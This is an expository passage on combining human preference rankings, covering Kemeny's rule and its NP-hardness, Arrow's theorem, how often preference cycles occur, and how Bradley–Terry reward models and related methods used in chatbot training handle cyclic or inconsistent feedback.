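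## Combining the rankings of several people

Contradictions in one rater's comparisons may come from a mistake, but combining several raters' comparisons can produce contradictions even when nobody has made a mistake. Suppose three people rank chatbot answers A, B and C from best to worst, the first as ABC, the second as BCA and the third as CAB. Two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. These majority preferences form a Condorcet cycle, although each person's ranking is coherent.

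A developer who needs a single ranking has to overrule somebody. John Kemeny proposed in 1959 to choose the ranking with the fewest disagreements, counted over all pairs of options and all people. For three answers we can work out the cost of every order:

| Order | Disagreements with ABC | With BCA | With CAB | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| BCA | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| CAB | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
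| ACB | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| BAC | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| CBA | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The three original rankings tie, and each puts a different answer first. Any rule that treats all people and all answers alike must leave the answers tied, because renaming A as B, B as C and C as A produces the same three rankings.

Some disagreement is unavoidable. On each pair, a ranking disagrees at least with the smaller camp. If it goes against the majority instead, the extra cost is the majority's margin, the difference in size between the two camps. So

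$$\text{cost} = \sum_{\text{pairs}} \text{smaller camp} \;+ \sum_{\text{contradicted majorities}} \text{margin}.$$

The first sum is the same for every ranking, so finding a Kemeny ranking is the same as finding a minimum repair of the majority preferences, with each arrow weighted by its margin. In this example, the first sum is 3 and ABC contradicts one majority, with a margin of 1, so the total for ABC is 3 + 1 = 4.

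### How hard Kemeny's rule is

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proved in 1989 that computing a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard. The proof uses the fact that votes can produce any preference graph, including those that are hard to repair. Two voters are enough to create an arrow from A to B. One ranks A first, B second and everything else below them. The other ranks everything else in the reverse order, followed by A and then B. They cancel out on every pair except A and B, where they agree. Repeating this for each arrow builds the whole graph, so a fast method for computing Kemeny rankings would also find minimum repairs quickly.

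This construction needs two voters per arrow, while a real panel may have only a handful of members. Dwork, Kumar and colleagues showed in 2001 that four voters are enough to make the problem NP-hard. Bachmeier and colleagues later found a simple reason, which Peters (2026) gives in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*. If we insert a new option in the middle of every arrow, the size of the minimum repair stays the same, and four voters can always produce the resulting graph. Adding two voters with opposite rankings changes no margin, so the result extends to every larger even number of voters.

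Hardness took longer to prove for odd numbers of voters. An odd number of voters can't tie, so their majority preferences always form a tournament, and a hardness proof can't use tied pairs. Bachmeier and colleagues proved hardness for seven voters in 2019. The cases of three and five remained open until July 2026, when Peters proved hardness for three voters, which implies it for five. Madarasi (2026) proved the same result independently in *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings*. Kemeny's rule is therefore NP-hard for every fixed number of voters from three up. With two voters the problem is easy, since either voter's ranking is a Kemeny ranking.

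GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra found the reduction in Peters's paper in about four hours, starting from a more complicated one for five voters that it had found earlier. Peters then simplified it with the help of AI models and had its correctness checked in Lean. The reduction starts from Max-Cut, the problem of dividing a network into two groups with as many links between them as possible. Each point becomes six blocks of options whose majority preferences have exactly two best orders, one for each group. Each link becomes two more options, which together add a fixed amount less disagreement if the ends of the link are in different groups. The ranking with the least total disagreement therefore gives a division with the most links between the groups.

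In these hard cases, every pair of options splits the three voters two to one. Madarasi shows that the problem becomes easy if every pairwise majority exceeds two thirds. Suppose more than two thirds of people prefer A to B, and more than two thirds prefer B to C. Then more than a third hold both preferences, and so prefer A to C. That leaves fewer than two thirds who can prefer C to A, so the majority on that pair must favour A. The majority preferences therefore can't form a cycle, and the majority order is the only Kemeny ranking. If we allow majorities of two thirds or less, the problem is NP-complete again. A developer can check whether every majority exceeds two thirds by counting votes.

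Deciding whether a particular answer comes first in some Kemeny ranking is probably harder than the problems in NP. To prove a "yes", we would have to show that some ranking with that answer on top has a certain number of pairwise disagreements with the voters, which is easy, and that no other ranking has fewer, for which nobody knows a short proof. Hemaspaandra, Spakowski and Vogel showed in 2005 that the problem is complete for $\Theta_2^p$, the class of problems that a polynomial-time program could solve if it could send a single batch of questions to a solver for NP problems. Here the batch would ask, for each possible number of disagreements, whether any ranking has that few and whether one with the given answer on top does. Madarasi proved that the problem is complete for this class even with three voters. He also proved that checking whether a proposed ranking is a Kemeny ranking is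 as hard as any problem whose "no" answers have short proofs. So a developer who is given a ranking has no fast general way to confirm that it is the best one.

### Other rules and approximate answers

Charles Dodgson (Lewis Carroll) suggested a different way to deal with cycles. A Condorcet winner is an option that a majority prefers to each of the others. When there isn't one, Dodgson's rule picks the option that would become one after the fewest swaps of adjacent options in people's rankings. Young's rule picks the option that would become one after removing the fewest voters. Determining the winner is complete for $\Theta_2^p$ under both rules too, so neither avoids the computational difficulty.

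Under Borda's rule, each person gives an option one point for every option they rank below it, and we sort the options by their totals. This takes a few additions per ballot. The rule amounts to sorting by wins, and Coppersmith, Fleischer and Rudra proved that this method produces a ranking with at most five times the minimum possible number of pairwise disagreements with the voters' rankings.

However, Borda's rule can overrule a majority. Suppose three people prefer answer A to B, two prefer B to A, and the developer adds C, a slightly worse paraphrase of B. The first three now rank the answers ABC, and the other two rank them BCA. A gets 6 points, B gets 7 and C gets 2, so B wins, although a majority prefers A to each of the others. Kemeny's rule would return ABC.

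Under idealised conditions, the usual way of fitting a reward model ranks answers by their Borda scores, as the next section explains. Adding near-copies of an answer can change these scores, and chatbots can produce endless paraphrases. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a remedy by Procaccia and colleagues, who give less weight to answers that have many near-copies. This requires choosing how to measure the distance between two answers.

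An even simpler method is to pick one person at random and use her ranking. On average, this costs at most twice as much as a Kemeny ranking. To prove it, let $d_i$ be the number of pairs on which person $i$ disagrees with some Kemeny ranking, and let $D$ be the sum of these numbers over all $n$ people. If persons $i$ and $j$ disagree about a pair, the Kemeny ranking must disagree with one of them, so they disagree on at most $d_i + d_j$ pairs. Using person $j$'s ranking therefore costs at most

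$$\sum_{i \ne j} (d_i + d_j) = D + (n-2)\,d_j.$$

The average of $d_j$ is $D/n$, so the average total distance from one person's ranking to everyone's rankings is at most $(2 - 2/n)\,D$. If we try each person's ranking and keep the one with the smallest total distance, it is guaranteed to meet this bound.

A guarantee of being within a factor of two of the best ranking is weak when people disagree a lot. If three people split two to one on every pair, any ranking disagrees with one or two of them on each pair, so even a ranking chosen without looking at the votes meets the guarantee. The second sum in the formula, which measures the disagreement above the unavoidable minimum, is more informative in such cases.

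Ailon, Charikar and Newman get a better guarantee by running their random-pivot method on the majority preferences, comparing the result with a randomly chosen input ranking, and keeping whichever has fewer pairwise disagreements with the input rankings in total. The expected number of disagreements is at most 11/7 of the minimum, or 4/3 if a linear program guides the pivots. Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy's approximation scheme can get as close to the minimum as we like, but it takes too long to run in practice.

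The table of sets described for a single rater is enough for ordinary elections, with pairwise vote margins in place of single judgments. Once the pairwise votes are counted, the number of voters no longer matters, and the table can handle about thirty options. In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) analysed 538 American ranked-choice elections with an average of five candidates and 70,794 voters. Five candidates give only 32 sets. For longer lists, Conitzer, Davenport and Kalagnanam (2006) reported that integer programming sometimes ranked 40 candidates in seconds, but their computer could not solve some randomly generated elections with 40 candidates and only five voters.

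Real cycles also tend to be small. In a 2021 election for a Minneapolis council seat, Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. Each of the three beat both remaining candidates. Contradicting the 15-vote win breaks the cycle with the least disagreement, so the Kemeny ranking starts with Arab, Gordon and Worlobah, in that order, and we can find it by hand. The city used instant runoff instead, which elected Worlobah.

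### Arrow's theorem

Faster computers would help with Kemeny's rule but not with the limit that Kenneth Arrow proved in the middle of the twentieth century. Arrow considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one group ranking. He proved that no such rule meets all of these conditions:

- Unanimity: if everyone prefers A to B, so does the group.
- Independence: the group's order of A and B depends only on how each person orders A and B.
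- No dictator: there is no person whose preferences the group always follows.

Most voting rules violate the independence condition. Suppose two people rank three answers ABC, three people rank them BCA, and two rank them CAB. A beats B by one vote, while B beats C and C beats A by three votes each. The Kemeny ranking is BCA, which contradicts only the narrowest majority, the one for A over B. If the developer then deletes C from the data, A ranks above B by four votes to three, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Borda's rule produces the same reversal.

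The full proof is longer, but a weaker version needs only three people. Suppose a rule satisfies unanimity and independence and also treats all people alike and all options alike. Suppose also that the three people rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB. Because the rule satisfies independence and treats people alike, the group's order of A and B can depend only on the two-to-one split in favor of A. B has the same majority over C, and C has the same majority over A, so the rule must treat the three pairs in the same way. Following the majority each time puts A above B, B above C and C above A, while following the minority gives the reverse cycle, so neither produces a ranking.

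Declaring a tie whenever the vote is two to one doesn't work either. If three people rank the options ABC, CAB and ACB, they split two to one between A and C and between B and C, so the group ranks A level with C and C level with B. A must then be level with B, although all three people prefer A to B. Arrow showed that the demands still conflict if we replace equal treatment with the weaker demand that nobody is a dictator.

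This argument does not depend on computational complexity. If P equalled NP, Kemeny rankings would take polynomial time to compute, but deleting C would still reverse the order of A and B. Borda's rule is already easy to compute, and it also violates independence. To avoid the theorem's conclusion, a developer must change the problem, for instance by collecting information about how strongly people feel or by choosing answers at random with suitable probabilities.

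Suppose an odd number of voters all place the candidates on the same scale from left to right, and each prefers candidates closer to her own position. Their majority preferences cannot form a cycle, because the majority always agrees with the voter in the middle. Arrow's theorem assumes that a rule must work for every possible set of rankings, so how much the theorem matters depends on how often cycles occur.

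### How often cycles occur

Theorists usually start from the impartial culture, in which each person picks a ranking at random, with all equally likely. Three people can rank three options in 216 ways, and 12 of these (5.6%) produce a cycle. With very many people, the figure rises to about 8.8%.

With more options, cycles become almost certain. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that for three or more people and $n$ options, the probability of at least one cycle is at least $1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n}$ for some positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$. For example, 300 answers can be divided into 100 separate groups of three. In the impartial culture the groups are independent, and with three raters each has a 1 in 18 chance of containing a cycle. The chance that no group contains one is $(17/18)^{100}$, or about 0.3%.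 The chance of no cycle at all is even lower, because cycles can also cross between groups.

The impartial culture is unrealistic, because some answers are better than others. Liu and colleagues therefore extended the result to a model in which each answer has a weight. A person fills her ranking from the top, choosing each next answer with probability proportional to its weight among those left. The result holds as long as the weights stay within fixed bounds while the list grows. It still assumes that people draw their rankings independently from the same distribution, with no shared scale like left and right. Because the bound is exponential with unknown constants, it is of little use for short lists, such as when raters see four answers per prompt.

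In political elections, cycles at the top are rare. Todd and Volić counted how many elections had a Condorcet winner:

| Data | Elections | With a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| American ranked-choice elections | 538 | 99.6% |
| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 98.7% |
| Australian elections | 328 | 100% |
| Internet polls | 22,309 | 73.6% |

These figures don't directly measure how often cycles occur. An election can have a Condorcet winner and a cycle among the losers, so some cycles may not show up in the table. But a tie for first place also leaves an election without a Condorcet winner, and ties are more likely in small polls. The internet polls with a Condorcet winner averaged 33 ballots for nine options.

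*Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) counts ties separately in a more varied collection of elections, which includes sports results. Of these elections, 86% have a Condorcet winner, and another 8% have an option that ties with some others but loses to none. In the remaining 6%, every option loses to another, so there must be a cycle. Among the elections that rank cities, 35% have a cycle of this kind.

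Cycles seem to be most common when the "voters" are conflicting criteria. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats measures such as accuracy, speed and length of output as voters that rank language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. In 51 of the subjects, at least one set of three measures produces a cycle among three models. This count is generous, since a single cycle is enough to include a subject. Still, accurate models are often slow, and such trade-offs make cycles likely. Ratings of chatbot answers may fall somewhere between the elections and this example, because raters share many standards but may weigh brevity, caution and detail differently. If each pair of answers gets only one rating, the majority's preferences are unknown, so the cycles can't be counted.

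### When a reward model overrules everyone

Companies that train chatbots usually pool the comparisons from all raters and fit a reward model, a learned function that gives each answer a numerical score, rather than compute a group ranking. Training adjusts the function to reduce a loss, a penalty that grows when the function scores the rejected answer above the chosen one. Like a voting rule, this procedure combines people's preferences, so we can ask whether it meets the same conditions.

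It can fail even unanimity. Ge, Halpern and colleagues proved this in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) for linear reward models, which score an answer by a weighted sum of its features. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the counterexample. Each answer has two features, $x$ and $y$. A larger group of raters values $x + y$, while a smaller group wants $x$ to be low. There are three answers, P, Q and R, and each has a near-copy. The table includes only the copy of R:

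| Answer | $x$ | $y$ | Larger group's score ($x+y$) | Smaller group's score ($-x$) | Learned reward (about $x$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 2 |
| Q | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy of R | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.01 |

The groups rank P, Q and R in opposite orders. The loss is lowest when the three rewards are evenly spaced in the larger group's order. The feature $x$ alone achieves this, so the trained model gives $y$ no weight. Both groups prefer the copy of R to R, but the model gives the copy a lower reward. This unanimous preference has almost no influence because R and its copy are so similar that their order hardly affects the loss.

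Unanimity can still fail with more flexible reward models. Hollender and Kraiczy proved this for polynomials of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two and suitable limits on their parameters. Polynomial rewards can also fail pairwise majority consistency, which requires the reward to reproduce the majority order whenever the majority preferences form a ranking.

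These proofs fix the size of the model first, then construct a set of answers that exceeds what the model can express. For polynomials of degree $d$, the construction uses $d(d+1)+2$ answers, which is 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. The proofs therefore don't show that a large model often makes such errors on ordinary data. The error in the example above is also nearly harmless, because the two answers are almost the same. It would matter more if training used many small errors in the same direction.

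Hollender and Kraiczy point out that large groups of raters are rarely unanimous, so they apply the result to written principles instead. Some developers have answers judged separately for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. With only three rankings to combine, unanimity is common, and a reward model that doesn't respect it can score an answer above one that is better by every principle.

Choosing the comparisons more carefully can restore unanimity. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that, under suitable assumptions, linear rewards satisfy unanimity if the differences between compared answers are equally long and point in all directions equally often. Majority consistency can fail even then. Real answers will not be spread so evenly, but the result suggests that developers could reduce violations of unanimity by changing which comparisons they collect or how they weight them, without changing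 how they train the model.

Ge and colleagues instead changed the rule to one that fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it tries the answers in order of how many majority contests they won and accepts the first that some linear reward could rank there without contradicting a unanimous preference. The rule satisfies both conditions, but it assumes that each person's ranking fits some linear reward.

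Without that assumption, a linear reward may be unable to express the required ranking. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, give the example of three answers described by a single feature, with values 0, 1 and 2. A linear reward can rank them in ascending or descending order, but it cannot put the middle one first. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore add a separate correction to each answer's reward, and use a linear program to find the smallest total correction that satisfies unanimity and the majority preferences. Before doing so, they break any cycles in the majority preferences by removing a feedback arc set that includes no unanimous preference.

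The corrections exist only for answers in the data, so they don't help with new ones. A second version of the program also penalises the linear part's mistakes, since that is the part a developer can deploy. Nasipuri and colleagues found about 16% fewer violations with this version than with the usual fitting method, on a data set that records each rater's judgments separately. The improvement is useful, but most of the violations remained.

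### Lotteries and average welfare

Another way to handle a cycle is to choose the winner at random. A maximal lottery assigns each answer a probability so that no other answer or lottery would win more than half the votes against it on average. For the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, each answer gets a probability of one third. If there is a Condorcet winner, it gets all the probability. A linear program finds a maximal lottery in polynomial time, even when the Kemeny ranking is hard to compute.

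The two methods can favour different options. In the Minneapolis election, the lottery gives each candidate in the cycle a probability proportional to the margin between the other two, so Worlobah gets 72%, Arab 23% and Gordon 5%. Kemeny's rule ranks Arab first, despite the narrow majority for Worlobah over Arab. The lottery gives Worlobah a high probability because someone who always chose Arab would lose to Worlobah by that majority.

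Nash learning from human feedback applies this idea to chatbots by training a chatbot to produce answers that people prefer to those of any competing chatbot. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), instead fits a reward model and then trains the chatbot to score highly on it.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, compare the two methods by the average welfare they produce. Suppose 60% of people value answer A at 0.6 and answer B at 0.5, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 1. On average, A is worth 0.36 and B 0.7. If everyone reliably chooses the answer they prefer, A wins 60% of the comparisons, so a method that follows the majority chooses A and produces about half the possible welfare.

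Mistakes can make the comparisons more informative, because the more reliable the raters are, the less their choices reveal about how much they care. In the Bradley–Terry model, the usual formula for noisy choice, a higher $\beta$ means more reliable choices. With $\beta = 10$, the people who slightly prefer A choose it only 73% of the time, so A wins 44% of all comparisons and B comes out ahead. With $\beta = 50$, A wins 60% again.

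A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best possible average welfare to the average welfare the method achieves. Halpern and colleagues summarise results for utilities between 0 and 1. If each rater makes only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least about $\beta/2$ when $\beta$ is large, and Nash learning achieves this bound. When nothing keeps the chatbot close to its original behaviour, RLHF has a distortion of at least about $\beta$ and at most some multiple of $\beta^2$.

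In practice, developers limit how far training can move the chatbot from its original behaviour. Gölz and colleagues found that RLHF can then be exponentially worse than Nash learning, and that its distortion has no upper bound if the pairs of answers are not drawn independently. These are worst cases over all possible populations, so we can't infer from them how much welfare a typical chatbot loses. I take them mainly as a reason to pay attention to how developers choose the pairs, which is easy to overlook and easy to change.

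Neither method represents minorities well. If 51% of people prefer one of two answers, both methods always choose it, unless another constraint on the chatbot prevents this. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, contrast this with random dictatorship, which picks a person at random and gives her favourite answer. Each group's favourite is then chosen in proportion to the group's size, and no group can gain influence by misreporting its preferences.

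Pairwise percentages are not enough to do this. If half of the raters rank the answers ABC and the other half CBA, every comparison splits evenly. The same happens if half rank them BAC and half CAB. Yet B is nobody's favourite in the first population and the favourite of half the people in the second. Kim and colleagues therefore work out which populations could have produced the percentages, and choose probabilities that give each group at least a guaranteed part of its share.

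Collecting better data would be simpler. Halpern and colleagues report that in some linear models, two comparisons from each person, but not one, are enough to identify how preferences are distributed in the population. A developer can use such methods only if the records show which comparisons came from the same person.

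## What a reward model does with inconsistent data

A reward model gives every answer one number, so its preferences are coherent whatever data it learns from. The NP-hard part of a repair is finding the coherent ranking that contradicts the fewest judgments. Training a reward model instead minimises a smoother measure of error, which takes far less computation but can lead to a different ranking.

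### Fitting Bradley–Terry scores

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, the formula for noisy choice given earlier. With $\beta$ set to 1, a rater prefers answer $i$ to answer $j$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)})$, where $r_i$ and $r_j$ are the answers' scores.

Training looks for the scores that make the recorded judgments as likely as possible. This is the same as minimising the loss

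$$L(r) = \sum_{\text{judgments}} \log\left(1+e^{-(r_w-r_l)}\right),$$

where $w$ is the answer the rater chose and $l$ the one she rejected.

A minimum repair counts every contradicted judgment as one unit, however far apart the two answers' scores are, whereas the loss depends on that gap. A judgment adds 3.05 to the loss if the scores contradict it by 3, and 0.74 if they contradict it by 0.1. Even a judgment that the scores agree with by 3 adds 0.05.

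This smoothness makes the problem easy. Each term is a convex function of the gap $r_w - r_l$, because its slope rises steadily from −1 to 0 as the gap grows. A sum of convex functions is convex, so the loss has no false minima, and a program that keeps adjusting the scores downhill approaches the lowest possible loss. A program can't follow the number of contradictions downhill in the same way, because that number stays constant as the scores move and jumps only when two answers tie or change places. In a chatbot's reward model, a neural network computes the scores, and the loss is not convex in the network's weights, so the guarantee no longer holds, though training usually works well anyway.

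At the minimum, the slope of the loss is zero in every score. This means that each answer's actual number of wins equals the number that the fitted model predicts:

$$\text{wins}_i = \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{n_{ij}}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}},$$

where $n_{ij}$ is the number of times raters compared $i$ with $j$. If raters compare every pair equally often, answers with more wins get higher scores, and answers with the same number of wins get the same score. The fitted scores therefore rank answers by Borda's rule. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation back to Ernst Zermelo in 1929. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell restated the result for RLHF in 2024.

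In the example with five answers, solving the equations gives B and C scores of 1.01 each, A a score of 0, and D and E scores of −1.01 each. The rater preferred B to C, but the fitted model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred to the other. It also gives B a 73% chance of being preferred to A, although she preferred A. As with sorting by wins, the resulting ranking can be one of the five minimum repairs or contradict up to twice as many judgments as they do, depending on how we break the two ties.

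With several raters, the scores can go against the majority's preference, as happened with Borda's rule when the developer added a paraphrase of answer B. Halpern and colleagues mention another common criticism of the rule, that it favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

Many developers collect several ratings of each pair and keep only the majority's choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, fitting scores to these labels ranks answers by how many majority contests they win, a method known as Copeland's rule. In the paraphrase example, this puts A first instead of B. Keeping only the majority's choice can therefore change the winner, even though it looks like noise removal. It also discards the size of each majority.

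The fitted scores also depend on which pairs raters compare. Suppose three equally large groups rank the answers ABC, BCA and CAB. Two thirds of people then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. If raters compare only A with B and B with C, the fitted score falls by $\log 2$ from A to B and again from B to C. The model then predicts that 80% of people prefer A to C, when only a third do. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025) point out in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* that leaving out a different pair would put a different answer first.

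Small differences in score can have large effects once a developer trains a chatbot on them. In the idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{kr}$, apart from a common factor, where $r$ is the answer's score and $k$ measures how strongly training pushes towards high scores. In the example, the score gap between B and A multiplies B's probability relative to A's by 2.8 when $k = 1$ and by about 160 when $k = 5$, even though the rater's only direct comparison of the two favoured A.

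### Data without contradictions

Perfectly coherent data cause a different problem, because no finite scores minimize the loss. Suppose every judgment agrees with one ranking and the scores follow that order. Doubling the scores widens every gap and lowers every term of the loss, and they can be doubled again without limit.

Finite best scores exist exactly when a chain of wins leads from every answer to every other, which makes the answers one strongly connected component. The five answers have finite scores only because the rater's cycles link them all in this way. If a sixth answer had lost to all of them, training would push its score towards minus infinity.

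When raters see only one pair of answers per prompt and judge it once, no chain of comparisons can lead back from the loser to the winner. If each answer's score could be set independently, training would therefore widen the gap between the winner's score and the loser's without limit. But the network computes the scores for all prompts with the same weights, so it can't widen each gap separately, and developers stop training after a limited number of steps. Some also penalize large scores, and others cap them, as Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) do in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*. The size of a gap may then reflect the cap or the length of training more than how strongly anyone prefers the winner.

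### Separating the ranking from the cycles

A fitted score doesn't show how much of the data it had to ignore. The method HodgeRank, which Jiang and colleagues introduced in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008), measures this by least squares. We code each judgment as $Y_{ij} = 1$ if the rater preferred $i$ to $j$ and $-1$ if she preferred $j$, then choose scores $s$ that minimise

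$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} \left(Y_{ij} - (s_i - s_j)\right)^2.$$

This only requires solving a system of linear equations. The differences $s_i - s_j$ are the part of the data that a ranking explains, and the remainder is the cyclic part. The sums of squares of the two parts add up to the sum of the squared judgments. When a rater has compared every pair once, each score is the answer's wins minus its losses, divided by the number of answers. Jiang and colleagues describe the method as a generalisation of Borda's rule that also handles missing comparisons and judgments of different strengths.

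The squares of the ten judgments in the example add up to 10. The scores are 0.4 for B and C, 0 for A, and −0.4 for D and E. They account for 3.2 of that total and leave 6.8 unexplained, which suggests that most of the data is cyclic.

But scores would also fail to fully explain the preferences of a perfectly coherent rater. If she ranked the answers ABCDE, the scores would be 0.8, 0.4, 0, −0.4 and −0.8, which explain only 8 of the 10 units. This happens because the coding records a margin of 1 for every pair, whereas with scores, margins of 1 for A over B and B over C add up to a margin of 2 for A over C. The unexplained share of a coherent ranking rises from one ninth with three answers towards one third as the number of answers grows.

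When every pair has been compared, we can correct for this. With five answers, the remainder is always 2 units plus 1.6 for each cycle of three. The rater has three such cycles (A-B-C, A-D-E and A-B-E), so her remainder is 2 + 4.8 = 6.8 units. Someone who flipped coins would average 2.5 cycles and a remainder of 6 units, so her judgments fit a ranking slightly worse than coin flips do on average.

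*Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) explains that a cyclic part in the data doesn't always mean that the preferences form a cycle, even when the data record the strength of each preference. Suppose A, B and C are evenly spaced, with a gap of $a$ between neighbours, and we add a cyclic part of strength $b$. Then A beats B and B beats C by $a + b$, while A beats C by $2a - b$. The preferences form a cycle only if $b$ is more than $2a$. If $b$ is less than $2a$, they still give the ranking ABC, although the margins don't match any set of scores.

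HodgeRank also divides the cyclic part into a local part and a harmonic part. The local part comes from loops of three answers that the rater has compared with one another. The harmonic part comes from longer loops with comparisons missing inside them. If she prefers A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A, and has never compared A with C or B with D, all of her data are harmonic. *Analysis of the inference of ratings and rankings in complex networks* (2024) uses the sizes of the parts to gauge how much each kind of loop affects the ratings. A developer has reason to collect the missing comparisons if the harmonic part is large, and to ask the same questions again if the local part is large.

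### How common cycles are in feedback data

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) looked for cycles in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. The data set has 57,477 votes on 64 models. The analysis excluded ties (31% of the votes) and then any pair of models with fewer than 100 remaining votes, which left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models.

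The cyclic part accounted for 4.2% of the variation. Random voting errors would produce some cyclic part even if true preferences fitted a single score per model, and in simulations this averaged 2.5%. Only 0.8% of the simulations reached 4.2%, so some of the cyclic part is probably real, but it is small. The 4.2% describes preferences between whole models, averaged over many prompts and voters, and covers only 74 of the 496 possible pairs. Preferences between answers to a single prompt could be more or less cyclic.

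Pásztor and colleagues got a much higher figure for individual prompts. They used HelpSteer2, a collection of about 12,000 dialogues that people rated for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They trained a separate reward model for each of the five attributes and let these models vote on 20 answers per prompt. Majority preferences contained a cycle for 57% of prompts:

| Cycles among the 20 answers | Share of prompts |
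|---|---|
| None | 43% |
| 1 to 9 | 33% |
| 10 to 99 | 17% |
| 100 to 999 | 4% |
| 1,000 or more | 3% |

The whole data set had almost 19 million cycles, most with ten or more answers. The count is so high partly because a few contradictions can create a huge number of overlapping cycles. Five voters who ranked 20 answers at random would produce about 79 three-answer cycles per prompt, not counting longer ones, so most of these prompts are far more orderly than random rankings.

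The five voters were also models standing in for attributes, and they agreed with the human ratings only 59% to 78% of the time. Each model gave every answer a single score, so all the cycles came from combining the models. The 57% therefore shows how easily conflicting criteria produce cycles, but it is little evidence of how often a human rater contradicts herself.

### Why richer features can expose cycles

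A typical reward model turns each answer into a list of features, called an embedding, and computes a score from them. Two answers with the same features must therefore get the same score. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, study what happens as the features become more detailed.

Let $p$ be the true share of people who prefer one answer to another, $\tilde p$ the average of $p$ over all pairs with the same features, and $q$ the reward model's prediction. A model that knew every $p$ would have the lowest possible loss, $L^*$. Dong and colleagues proved that any reward model's excess over this is exactly

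$$L(r) - L^* = \mathbb{E}\left[D(p \,\|\, \tilde p)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[D(\tilde p \,\|\, q)\right],$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability is from another, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over pairs. The first term is the information lost because the features can't tell some answers apart. The second is the cost of describing what remains with a single score per answer.

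In their example, two thirds of people prefer the first answer to the second, two thirds prefer the second to the third, and two thirds prefer the third to the first. Two yes-or-no features describe each answer. The first answer has only feature one, the second has only feature two, and the third has both. With only feature one as input, the reward model can't distinguish the first answer from the third, so it must predict an even split between them. With both features, it can distinguish all three answers, but no scores fit the cycle. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each score gap would have to be $\log 2$, so the three gaps would add up to $3\log 2$, but gaps around a cycle must add up to zero.

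Dong and colleagues also derived a lower bound on the excess loss:

$$L(r) - L^* \ge 2e + \tfrac12\,\ell_\delta^2\, P_\delta.$$

The bound holds for rewards whose predictions are no more extreme than $\tilde p$. Here $e$ is the average squared difference between $p$ and $\tilde p$, and $P_\delta$ is a weighted probability that three random answers form a cycle in which every majority exceeds one half by at least $\delta$. $\ell_\delta$ is the score gap that corresponds to such a majority. More detailed features make $e$ smaller but can reveal more cycles. In the three-answer example with both features, the bound is about a third of the true value.

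They tested the idea on ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and human judgments of chatbot dialogues, using pretrained language models to produce the features. As they increased the number of features, the first term fell and the second rose. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number.

Richer features can't make the best possible reward model worse if each set of features includes the previous one, as their theory assumes. A model with more features can then reproduce the scores it had with fewer, so its lowest possible loss can't increase. In the three-answer example, the best reward gives all three answers the same score with either set of features. The excess loss is therefore identical, but the richer features change its classification from lost information to unexplained cycles. An increase in the total must come from something else, such as scores that were not fully fitted.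 With limited data, a richer model could also fit noise, but that is a different and more familiar problem.

The result is still useful for diagnosis. If most of the excess loss comes from the second term, better features won't help, and a developer needs a different kind of model or separate models for different groups. The same decomposition applies to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model, because DPO still gives each answer one number. It computes that number from how much training has changed the answer's probability.

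Further training does not automatically find a good balance either. Dong and colleagues studied a loop that fits a reward, shifts the chatbot towards answers with high rewards, and then fits a new reward to comparisons of the new answers. They proved that neither the information lost nor the probability of cycles has to fall from one round to the next. The loop can stop changing only when all remaining answers have the same reward. In a ten-round simulation, the total excess loss rose.

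### Models that keep the cycles

A developer can train a preference model, which predicts the result of each comparison rather than scoring each answer. The simplest kind takes both answers as input together. It can represent any pattern of preferences, but comparing every pair among 20 answers takes 190 runs of the network, while scoring them with a reward model takes 20.

Low-rank models avoid most of this cost. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) gives each answer a short list of numbers $v$ and scores one answer against another by

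$$s(i,j) = v_i^\top W v_j,$$

where $W$ is a matrix chosen so that swapping the answers reverses the sign. The network runs once per answer, and the remaining arithmetic is cheap.

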